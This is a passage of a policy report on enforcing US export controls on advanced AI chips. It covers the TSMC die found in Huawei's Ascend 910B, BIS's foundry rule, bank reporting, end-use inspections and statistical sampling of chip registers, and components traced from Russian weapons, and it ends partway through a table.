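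In the worst known failure of customer checks, Huawei obtained chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced chips, without anyone having to smuggle them out of a warehouse. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of American controls. In October 2024, the Canadian company TechInsights, which takes electronics apart to study them, found a TSMC-made die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) inside a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor.

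TechInsights told TSMC about the die, and TSMC notified the US government. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

Sophgo would have passed many of the checks described above, because it was a real company that designed AI chips and was not on the Entity List when it placed the orders. But a foundry sees much more than an ordinary seller, because the customer has to send it the complete layout of the chip. TSMC therefore knew that this was a very large processor to be made with an advanced manufacturing process. A chip powerful enough for an AI data center could have needed a license for China regardless of who ordered it.

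TSMC had also made Huawei's earlier Ascend 910 before the ban, so in principle it could have compared the two layouts. Foundries have good reasons not to do this routinely, because layouts are among their customers' most valuable secrets and a customer would not want staff searching its design for similarities to a competitor's. But a foundry could run an automated comparison against the designs of banned customers and let people see the layouts only if it found a match.

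The size of the orders was another warning sign. In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government sources in reporting that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B dies that ended up with Huawei. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put the number at nearly three million. Either would be a remarkable number for a designer with no well-known AI product of its own, and TSMC could have asked the designer who was buying the dies.

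One failure at a foundry can let through more computing power than years of smuggling by resellers. An Ascend 910B has roughly a third of the computing power of an H100, according to published specifications. Two million dies would therefore equal around 650,000 H100s, before losses in packaging and any shortage of memory. That is more than four times the 140,000 smuggled chips in CNAS's central estimate for 2024, although TSMC made the dies over a longer period.

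The discovery also came too late to stop the deliveries, because TechInsights could identify the die only after Huawei had built it into a product and someone had obtained that product. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Because the maximum civil penalty is generally twice the value of the transactions, a penalty of that size would imply sales of at least $500 million.

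### How the foundry rule responded

BIS issued its foundry due-diligence rule in January 2025, three months after the discovery, and required companies to comply by the end of that month, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New BIS Rule Expands Export Controls and Due Diligence Requirements* (2025). Foundries and packagers must now presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data center chip. TSMC could previously make a chip if it had no reason to know of a problem, but it now needs evidence that the chip is allowed.

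WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) sets out three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is "approved" or "authorized" and attests that the chip falls below the performance threshold.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and verifies the number of transistors in the finished product.
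- A packaging company approved by BIS verifies the number of transistors.

The usual limit is 30 billion transistors, with higher limits in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. An H100 has 80 billion, while the main chip in a recent phone has about 20 billion. BIS counts transistors because a foundry can estimate them without relying on the designer, by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of its manufacturing process. At about 90 million transistors per square millimeter, typical of TSMC's 7-nanometer process, a die reaches the limit at roughly 330 square millimeters. The main die in Huawei's original Ascend 910 measured about 456 square millimeters, so it would have exceeded the limit.

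The packaging requirements guard against a designer dividing a large processor into several small dies, each below the transistor limit, and having them joined in China. If a foundry or an approved packager joins the dies outside China, it can count the transistors in the finished chip.

BIS at first gave "authorized" status to designers based in Taiwan and many allied countries. Since April 13, 2026, designers have had to apply for approval to keep that status, and it lasts only 180 days after the application, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Foundries also have to send BIS quarterly reports about authorized designers. The reports should let BIS compare a customer's orders at different foundries, which no single foundry can do.

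A Chinese company could still set up a design firm in, say, Singapore and order chips that stay under the transistor limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule makes this harder. It gives designers in places where AI chips need a license fewer ways to overcome the presumption, and it requires foundries to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. According to Morrison Foerster, the changes affect designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

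*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reports that BIS sharply cut back the fast track through approved packagers to stop Chinese firms from using shell companies in third countries. The article says this also hurts honest businesses, because Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers used the same track to handle orders from foreign designers quickly.

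The foundry rule is probably the strongest customer check because very few companies can make advanced chips, they have a lot to lose, and they can measure the product itself. A reseller of finished servers has none of these advantages. The rule doesn't address the dies Huawei already has or Nvidia chips that someone diverts after a lawful sale.

### What a bank sees

Banks know very little about what their customers buy. In an ordinary wire transfer, a bank sees the names and accounts of the sender and recipient, the amount, the date and sometimes a short note such as an invoice number. It does not normally see the chip model, the delivery address or the end user. If the note reads "computer equipment", the payment could be for laptops or for servers with B200 chips.

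Many international payments also pass through intermediary banks. When a Hong Kong company sends dollars to a Malaysian one, the transfer usually goes through a bank in the United States, so American authorities can see payments between foreigners. But the American bank may know neither company and may process the transfer automatically in seconds. If the companies pay in yuan through banks elsewhere, the American bank doesn't see the payment at all.

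A letter of credit gives a bank much more information. The buyer's bank promises to pay once the seller presents certain documents, typically an invoice, a packing list and a bill of lading or air waybill. Bank staff can read the description of the goods and see where they are going, but they examine only the documents, so a convincing false invoice passes. Most international trade doesn't use letters of credit, because companies that trust each other prefer to send an invoice and wait for payment.

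Some smuggling payments are suspicious even without these documents. According to Morrison Foerster, nearly $4 million arrived by wire from China in the Janford case, although the company's paperwork named customers in Malaysia and Thailand. The law firm advises banks to look for payers who don't match the listed end users and for new companies that start making large cross-border payments soon after a change in export rules, and both signs were present at ALX.

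A bank usually has the payer's name but not the shipping papers, a freight forwarder has the reverse, and the seller has both. In the ALX and Janford cases, the alleged smugglers were the exporters themselves, so the companies best placed to notice a mismatch between the payer and the shipping papers were allegedly hiding it.

### Suspicious activity reports

American banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department. A bank generally has 30 days to file the report after it detects the activity, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. Filing a report does not block the payment, and the bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. Investigators can search the reports by name, account or keyword.

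Servers can be flown from Malaysia to China in an afternoon, so a report filed within the deadline will usually come too late to stop that shipment. It can still help with later shipments, especially if it reveals who is paying several apparently unrelated companies.

FinCEN and BIS have tried to make these reports more useful for export controls. In June 2022 they jointly asked banks to look for attempts to evade the controls on Russia and to include a keyword in the reports so that BIS could find them. In May 2023 they added more specific warning signs, such as a company founded after the invasion of Ukraine that traded in high-priority electronics from a country without similar controls. A third joint notice, in November 2023, extended the approach to evasion anywhere in the world and introduced another keyword.

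BIS went further in guidance to banks in October 2024. The EAR forbid anyone, including banks, to finance a transaction knowing that it involves a violation. BIS recommended that banks check customers against its lists when opening accounts and regularly afterward, ask exporters about their compliance procedures, and review past payments for red flags. It didn't expect them to check every payment for red flags in real time. For cross-border payments probably linked to exports, it asked for real-time screening only against a narrower set of restricted names.

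This is a reasonable compromise, since banks process far too many payments to investigate each one before it goes through. But immediate screening, like list screening by sellers, misses new front companies because they are not on the list. Reviewing past payments is more likely to find them, though usually after the goods have shipped.

FinCEN's published figures concern Russia. In September 2023 it said it had identified 333 reports of suspected export control evasion, filed between June 2022 and July 2023. They covered nearly $1 billion of suspicious activity, or about $3 million per report. Many of the reports involved companies in third countries that appeared to be buying American goods for Russian customers.

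The $1 billion is not an estimate of smuggling, because some of the suspicious payments may have been lawful, more than one bank may have reported the same money, and banks must have missed other payments. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, so only about one in 14,000 belonged to this group. Evasion may have been rare, but more likely banks find it hard to recognize.

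BIS's May 2025 guidance on AI chips lists detailed warning signs for exporters and data center companies, and banks can use some of them too. The law keeps suspicious activity reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any bank reported the payments from China in the Hao Global case.

### Sellers profit from the sale

A chip that reaches a Chinese military laboratory harms the United States but doesn't reduce the seller's revenue. The seller pays for compliance staff and loses the sale if they reject an order. If the customer lied, the seller also faces little legal risk unless it knew about the diversion or ignored clear warnings.

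The higher a seller's profit margin, the greater the chance of punishment must be to make an illegal sale unprofitable on average. If the punishment is the maximum civil penalty of twice the value of the sale, that chance must exceed 5% for a server builder with a gross margin of 10%, and 35% for a chip designer with a margin of 70%. This rough calculation leaves out prison terms, damage to a company's reputation and the possibility that BIS bars it from exporting, any of which could matter more than the fine. But it also assumes that the government can collect the fine, which is often untrue for small foreign resellers.

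Individual employees can have weaker incentives to comply than the company as a whole. A sales manager may earn a bonus this quarter for an order that leads to a penalty five years later, when the manager may have left. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say a senior executive pressed the compliance staff to hurry.

Shortages can improve sellers' incentives to check customers. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, refusing a doubtful buyer costs it little because another customer will take the chips. Refusing a buyer costs more for a distributor with unsold servers, or for Nvidia if demand falls. Customer checks may therefore become less careful when chips are easier to obtain.

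### Cost, privacy and false alarms

Companies reasonably object to doing more because ownership research is expensive, particularly for small firms. Fenwick notes that the Affiliates Rule caused difficulties for businesses without ready access to ownership data. A small distributor might have to pay for a database subscription and still find nothing useful about a company in the British Virgin Islands.

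Tighter checks would also require companies to share information they would rather keep private. A reseller that tells Nvidia who its customers are risks losing them if Nvidia decides to sell to them directly. Reports on a company's owners can contain personal details that privacy laws protect. These concerns seem strongest when the information goes to a supplier or competitor, and weaker when it goes only to BIS or to an auditor bound to secrecy.

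False alarms are a serious problem for banks. In a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, 19 banks reported reviewing around 16 million automated alerts and filing about 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. At the typical bank, law enforcement followed up on only about 4% of the reports. These figures suggest that roughly one alert in 600 led to a known follow-up. The institute has an interest in showing that the reporting rules are burdensome, and a report can help an investigator who never contacts the bank. But asking banks to file more reports about "computer equipment" would probably add many more false alarms than useful evidence.

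Sellers of AI servers have an easier task because they handle far fewer transactions. On a $57 million order, a company can afford to spend $50,000, less than 0.1% of the order's value, on an investigator who visits the buyer and reads its lease.

### Accredited auditors and tougher checks

Avellar and Grunewald propose limiting the more expensive checks to high-risk customers. Exporters would collect the names of major shareholders and directors, the ownership percentages and the location of the data center, then use specialized software to trace links to restricted companies. They would sign a standard form confirming what they had checked and upload it to BIS with the evidence. A false statement on the form would be easier to punish than a vague claim that staff had been careful.

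An accredited outside auditor could then check the exporter's work. The requirement might apply to any customer that bought more than a set number of restricted chips within a year. BIS software would compare the auditors' reports with licenses, export filings and serial numbers, and flag any large customer with no report. This would help catch exporters that tried to avoid scrutiny by not mentioning a customer. The comparison would work less well for sales between foreign companies, which never appear in American export filings.

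Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of both measures as medium, meaning a sophisticated smuggler could still get around them. They based these ratings on their own judgment, not on tests. They also point out that customer checks happen before the sale and can't monitor what the buyer does afterward. No accreditation system for export auditors exists yet.

Whoever designs an audit scheme for exporters will have to decide who chooses and pays the auditors. If the exporter does, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally, each plant hired its own pollution auditor. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of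 their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

Auditing exports is harder than auditing pollution, because an auditor can measure smoke from a chimney but has to infer who really controls a company. BIS could still copy the main features of the pollution audits by charging exporters a fee, assigning the auditors itself and rechecking a sample of their work. This would cost exporters about the same as hiring auditors directly, and the auditors would have much less reason to please them.

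## Inspections after delivery

Somebody has to visit the site to find out whether servers are still where the customer said they would be. BIS does this through end-use checks, in which officials visit a company to confirm that it is genuine or that delivered goods are where they should be. A pre-license check takes place before BIS decides on a license, and a post-shipment verification takes place after delivery.

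### What a check involves

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes the process. An analyst picks a shipment, buyer or destination that looks risky in shipping records, license files or intelligence reports. The analyst notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit through the US embassy. At the site, the officer looks for the goods, checks how the company is using them and collects evidence such as photographs. The analyst then records one of three ratings, which a supervisor has to approve:

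- Favorable: the company is complying with the rules and the terms of any license.
- Unfavorable: there are signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to someone else.
- Unverified: the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused entry or had no office at its address.

After a bad result, the analyst should put the company on an internal watch list. An unfavorable rating should also lead to an investigation, and an unverified one can put the company on the public Unverified List, which brings extra scrutiny of its future purchases.

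Most of the inspectors are export control officers, BIS staff who work at American embassies and consulates. In countries without an officer, special agents may fly in from the United States. BIS also borrows staff from the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to promote American exports. In a review of firearms exports, GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that BIS had no guidance to ensure that these borrowed staff were qualified and impartial.

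US officials have no special right to enter a data center in Malaysia. BIS can refuse licenses and impose fines, but it can't get a search warrant there. To inspect the site, it needs the company to let its officials in and the host government to tolerate foreign officials gathering evidence on its territory.

### How much BIS can check

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before licensing. The rest, 97% of the total, took place after shipment, so they could detect a diversion but not prevent it.

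Export control officers carried out about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,620. There were only 11 officers in 2025, according to a bill reproduced by congress.wiki, so each averaged nearly three checks a week, often across several countries. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) lists six officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. According to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony by the head of the bureau, the number of enforcement officials abroad has since risen to 25, and the administration wants 65.

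The enforcement budget has also grown, from $87 million in fiscal 2025 (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*) to $122 million in fiscal 2026. The administration has requested $301 million for enforcement in fiscal 2027, as part of $450 million for the whole agency. The agency's 2026 budget was $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

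The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give BIS $414.2 million, most of what the administration asked for. Fiscal 2027 began in October, but BIS is still running on stopgap funding that expires on December 11. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated December 8, would extend that funding to March 19, 2027. Stopgap laws generally hold agencies near the previous year's spending, so most of the new officers would have to wait.

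In fiscal 2024, BIS selected 174 of 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification, about one in 10,000. BIS has objected to these comparisons because most American exports, such as farm goods, are harmless or outside its jurisdiction. This is fair, so a comparison with AI chips alone is more useful.

Nobody publishes a count of controlled chips abroad. In October 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company had sold about four million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 18% of AI computing power is outside both the United States and China. If the same share of Hopper chips is in other countries, that is about 720,000 chips, or 90,000 eight-chip servers, and newer chips add many more. The 1,840 checks have to cover all of these as well as aircraft parts, machine tools and everything else BIS controls.

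The number of sites is much more manageable. Malaysia has 117 approved data center projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Visiting each once a year would require about 6% as many checks as BIS made in 2025, though carefully inspecting a large data center takes much longer than an ordinary check.

More officers won't help much if nobody acts on their findings. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 through 2024 and found 99 still open, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open more than a year, and in 13 cases analysts had failed to put Chinese parties with bad results on the watch list.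 BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the bureau's case system can't alert anyone to an overdue check. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

The earlier audit, which covered checks related to Russia, found similar problems with how BIS chose its targets. Eight analysts searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, and one looked back a year while another looked back five. Of 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023, 38 were unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS cites the combined rate of almost 20% as evidence that the checks work. The checks did find suspicious companies, but most of the bad results were visits that officers couldn't complete, and some led to no further action. One company ignored the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated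 it.

### How many chips to inspect

An inspector can detect missing chips in a data center without examining every chip, by checking a random sample from a register of the chips that should be there. If a share f of them is missing, each chip picked is present with probability 1 − f, and all n chips in a sample are present with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 5% are missing, checking 60 chips gives about a 95% chance.

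| Share missing | Chips missing from a site of 10,000 | Chance that 60 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 3,700 | Over 99.9% | 7 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 500 | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 45% | 299 |

The first row uses the share of Megaspeed's imports that Nvidia did not find installed at Megaspeed's sites. An inspector with a list of what should be there would find a gap that large after a few random checks.

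Sixty checks detect a given percentage of missing chips about as well at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with 10,000. But at the larger site, 1% is 1,000 chips, worth about $28 million at the price in the failed order by Zheng's group, and 60 checks would fail to detect a loss of that size more often than not.

The inspector has to pick each serial number from the register and then look for that chip, because a sample taken from the racks would include no missing chips. It also helps to pick one chip from each of 60 different servers. A smuggler who moves complete servers takes all eight chips at once, so checking the other seven in a server adds little.

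The calculation makes three assumptions that end-use checks often fail to meet. One is that the register is trustworthy, but BIS mostly knows what companies shipped, not what each site now holds. Even a register compiled honestly goes out of date as chips fail and are replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips in which the operator replaced about 0.45% a year because of failures. If a site kept no record of a year's replacements, 60 checks would have about a 24% chance of finding at least one. A single mismatch is therefore a reason to ask for repair records, but unrecorded replacements are much less likely to explain several.

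The formula also holds only if the serial numbers are genuine and the operator has no warning. The serial numbers on the replica servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly fake, and BIS usually arranges its visits in advance. An operator with several data centers could use that time to move servers to the one being inspected. Inspecting all of its sites on the same day would make this harder. BIS could also make short-notice access a condition of a license, and it can do so for more shipments now that those to five more countries generally need one.

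### Site visits, video and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare four ways to check whether chips are still at an authorized site. They rate a method "high" if even a well-funded buyer with state backing would find it difficult to evade. They gave stricter customer checks a lower rating, "medium". One of the methods they rate "high" uses the chip itself, by measuring how quickly it answers a distant server.

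| Method | Effectiveness | Maturity | Access to the operator's site or systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | High | Established | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
| Random request to return a chip | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |

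Site visits deserve a high rating only if inspectors do more than read labels. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly answered questions during the inspection while posing as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of the company's representatives beforehand, look for signs that someone has moved a label, and check that the equipment works.

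A working older server with a new label might still pass inspection. For stronger proof, they suggest a cryptographic check. An advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key. The inspector's equipment sends the chip a random number, the chip uses its key to produce a response, and the inspector checks that response against information from the manufacturer. A different chip can't produce the right response, whatever its label. The inspector should connect directly to the server, so that the response has to come from the machine in the room.

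The cryptographic check takes little time on a server that is already running. Boxed servers in a warehouse need power and cooling first, so checking 60 of them could take days. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest screening by serial number first, then confirming with the cryptographic check.

Fixed cameras cost less than repeated visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses cameras in containers that reveal tampering to watch nuclear material between visits. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to watch missile-engine test stands. Cameras in a data center could sign their footage cryptographically, and each could be placed in view of another to record any tampering. The main risk is that someone replaces the real video feed with a convincing AI-generated one.

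A camera can show whether anyone has removed a rack, but not which chips are inside it. It therefore seems most useful after an inspector has verified the chips in person.

In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building while a remote auditor tells them where to go. The auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code, open a particular server or find a serial number from a random list. These unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a prepared video. BIS could do many more walkthroughs than visits because nobody has to travel, but the auditor can't handle the equipment and depends on the company's employee for every view.

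Random return requests avoid most of these problems because the owner sends the chip to the inspector. BIS would pick a serial number from a central register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check that it was genuine and return it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The embassies would need secure storage and people who can recognize a fake chip, and the register doesn't exist yet.

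They expect the burden on owners to be small because data centers already replace failed chips, about nine a year for every 2,000. That seems right for an occasional request. But if 5% of a site's chips were missing, BIS would need about 60 requests to have a 95% chance of detecting it. That is nearly seven times the number of chips a 2,000-chip site normally replaces in a year. At a site with 100,000 chips, where about 450 fail each year, 60 requests would add only 13% to normal replacements. Return requests suit large operators better. For small ones, BIS could send a few requests to each and follow up on any that weren't met.

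### The undeclared site

Even perfect inspections of the sites a company has declared can miss violations elsewhere. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and accounted for the material there. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons program, partly at the same complex, in buildings the inspectors had no right to enter. The program's scale became clear only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the IAEA's failure partly to its mechanical focus on individual facilities. The agency later began to combine inspections with many other kinds of information about each country.

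An AI company could likewise have every server on its inventory in place while another company buys servers on its behalf and sends them elsewhere. Prosecutors allege that this kind of buying on another company's behalf happened with Megaspeed.

Chip inspectors have one advantage over nuclear inspectors. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few factories and have serial numbers, so a register could list every chip made and require a current owner and address for each. Inspectors could then investigate any chip without an address, even if they didn't know which building to search. But keeping addresses up to date would require resellers in many countries to report their sales, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every government would cooperate.

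### What host governments allow and do themselves

China has the strongest reasons to resist American inspections. Its government objects to US export controls as "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law in other countries. Its data security law forbids organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit what BIS can investigate in China.

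But BIS has some leverage. In October 2022 it announced that if a foreign government prevented a check on a company for 60 days, it would begin putting that company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days on the Entity List. Post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, then fell to 174. The end of China's pandemic travel restrictions probably accounts for part of the rise, but the timing suggests that the threat also helped.

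Better access to China would help BIS check licensed sales, such as Nvidia's H200s, because the license names a Chinese recipient. It would help much less in finding smuggled servers, because their export papers name a company in another country. Cooperation from countries like Malaysia and Singapore matters more for smuggling.

Malaysia introduced its permit rule in July 2025. *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), a statement by the trade ministry (MITI), said the rule would close regulatory gaps while the government considered adding the chips to its main list of controlled goods. The ministry also wanted companies in Malaysia to avoid "secondary sanctions", penalties from another country for dealing with parties it has sanctioned.

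The legal basis may be narrower than the ministry's statement suggests. It is a general provision that requires exporters to give 30 days' notice if they know or suspect that goods will support a restricted activity. According to Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), the law defines such activities in terms of weapons of mass destruction. On a plain reading, an exporter with no such suspicion therefore needn't give notice. Customs appears to read the rule more broadly, since The Straits Times reported that re-exporting the 72 servers seized in June 2026 would have required a permit. The maximum fine for a company is 20 million ringgit, less than half the value of that shipment, though individuals can also go to prison for up to ten years.

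Malaysian police have been investigating chip diversion since April 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). They are looking at whether smugglers used the country as a transit hub and whether local companies acted as proxies. In November 2026 the government was still asking Washington to clarify its requirements so it could pass them on to the 117 data center projects. Malaysia has a lot to lose from the uncertainty. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centers had stalled.

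The United States could give host countries more reason to help. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Republican Senator Cotton (2025) credited Malaysia with cracking down and proposed helping its officials find out who owns new data center companies. He also suggested faster customs clearance for chips with built-in protections against diversion, which would reward honest importers for accepting those protections.

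Singapore's customs service enforces the country's own controls on strategic goods, which largely follow lists agreed among many countries. Its ministers have said that Singapore is not obliged to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but that it won't let companies use their links to Singapore to evade those controls. The fraud charges described earlier show that Singapore can take serious enforcement action under this policy, though it could act more quickly if the United States shared more information.

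## Semiconductors in Russian weapons: evidence since 2022

The controls that the United States and its allies imposed on Russia in 2022 are the largest test so far of whether monitoring can keep ordinary chips from a determined buyer. An inspector can pick a server's serial number from a register and ask to see the machine, but the chips in a Russian drone usually have no serial numbers, and investigators see them only after the drone has come down. Investigators do have a large collection of the diverted goods, which they mostly lack for AI chips.

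### Cheap parts, many sellers

Russia buys electronics in small lots. From January to October 2023, it imported high-priority goods for its war in more than 800,000 transactions, according to *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The average transaction was worth about $11,000, roughly a twentieth of the price of one AI server in the failed order by Zheng's group. The $50,000 buyer investigation suggested earlier for a large server order would cost more than four times as much as the goods in an average transaction.

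As with AI servers, the manufacturer sells through distributors and rarely knows the final buyer. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025) describes what happened when investigators asked a European company about one of its relays, which had been found in a North Korean missile fired at Ukraine. The company listed the problems: the relay has many civilian uses, it goes through several distributors, it has no serial number, and the company can't see or control resales.

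Even when a chipmaker sells directly, it may learn little about the buyer. The Senate staff found that Texas Instruments, a large American chipmaker, let customers on its website tick a box to confirm that they were not military users. When BIS asked about a buyer who seemed to be helping Russia, the company had only this confirmation.

The components also weigh very little. One recent drone contained 98 foreign components, so 1,000 such drones would need about 98,000. If each component weighed a gram, the total would be less than 100 kilograms, about half the weight of one packed AI server.

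### What was in the wreckage

In the summer of 2022, the British think tank Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) published *Silicon Lifeline*, the first large inventory of foreign-made components in Russian weapons. It examined 27 Russian military systems, including cruise missiles and communications equipment. *Silicon Lifeline* identified at least 450 different foreign-made components, of which 317 appeared to come from American companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022).

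Later inventories were larger and had similar proportions. By February 2024, Ukraine's corruption prevention agency had documented 2,797 foreign components, 72% of them American. In August 2026, Ukraine reported 5,816 foreign parts from 202 weapon systems, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*. The totals grew because investigators took apart more weapons, so the increase doesn't show that Russia was using more foreign parts.

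Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organization that traces diverted weapons, has documented more than 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons used in Ukraine. It found American brands on a third of the parts in Russian missiles and drones. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 72%, because it is a share of all parts, including Russian ones, while the 72% is a share of foreign parts only. A chip with an American brand may also have been made in a factory outside the US, or may be counterfeit, as CAR has confirmed with manufacturers for some of the parts.

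Dependence on foreign parts varies a lot between weapons. In a sample of 3,211 components, Russian companies had made about 36% of the missile components but only 7% of the drone components. The Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile, contains many simple and medium-complexity chips from Russia and Belarus, according to NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption organization. But NAKO also found that 78% of the microelectronics in the navigation system of the Iskander, an older ballistic missile, were of American origin (B4Ukraine, *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin*).

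Drones show the same unevenness. By May 2026, Chinese parts made up 65% of the foreign electronics in the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed drone. In two newer jet-powered models, American companies still accounted for more than 70%, according to *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026). Russia has apparently replaced much of what it can, and the remaining American parts are probably the hardest to do without.

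### What a date code proves

Many chips carry a four-digit code for the year and week of production. A diode marked 2607, for example, dates from the seventh week of 2026. If a missile or drone contains a part made after February 2022, that part can't have come from a pre-war stockpile. Conflict Armament Research first found such a part in March 2023.

The most recent case is a Geran-4 drone that Ukrainian forces shot down on August 12, 2026. Twelve of its foreign components had readable dates: seven from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. They included timing chips with markings consistent with CTS, an American company, from January, February and March 2026, according to *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026). The newest of these chips was therefore in a drone in flight less than six months after it was made.

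Still, the newest part in a weapon shows only the shortest delivery time. Other parts in the drone may have taken years to arrive, and 86 of the 98 parts had no readable date. The Geran-4 is also a new model, so Russia had to buy parts for it recently, even if it had stocks of parts for older weapons.

A recent manufacturing date shows that someone got the part to Russia while controls were in force, but not who broke the rules. Hayes reports no evidence that any of the manufacturers exported such parts directly to Russia after the invasion, and the first few sales in the chain may have been lawful. The date can also be false, since counterfeiters sometimes print new markings on old chips. A recent chip from a Chinese company that isn't subject to Western rules is not evidence of a violation.

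An old manufacturing date doesn't prove that Russia bought a chip before the controls began, because distributors can hold chips for years. This delay also makes one of CAR's findings harder to interpret. In a Kh-69 cruise missile recovered in August 2024, CAR found that Russian companies had made 29% of the components dated 2021, but 90% of those dated 2023 and 94% of those dated 2024. Russia may have switched quickly to its own chips, but the newest parts would be mostly Russian even without a switch if foreign chips spend a year or two with intermediaries while Russian ones go straight to the missile factory. Both the switch and the delay probably contributed, and the figures come from only one missile.

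### Tracing a part to a buyer

To trace a component, CAR photographs its markings and asks the manufacturer which distributor received that batch. It then asks the distributor who the buyer was, and continues along the chain until someone doesn't know or won't answer. One batch can go to several customers, so a trace often ends with a list of possible buyers.

Comparing traces can narrow the search to companies that appear in several supply chains. CAR traced two components from North Korean missiles fired at Ukraine in 2024. The same European manufacturer had made one in 2017 and the other in 2021, and had lawfully shipped both types to a distributor in Hong Kong. The distributor's reported customers for the component found in March were three wholesalers in China, one of which had also bought the type found in two more missiles in September. Across hundreds of supply chains, many of CAR's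 traces have led to a handful of large distributors. If that pattern holds more generally, supervising those few companies more closely could be much more effective than asking every manufacturer to screen its direct customers more strictly.

The method depends on answers, and CAR has struggled to get them. It sent more than 1,500 requests to manufacturers between February 2022 and April 2025. The Senate staff looked at how four American chipmakers had responded:

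| Company | Trace requests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments | More than 100 since August 2022 | No findings provided to CAR by July 2024 |
| Analog Devices | 20 | No engagement by March 2024; contacted CAR that July |
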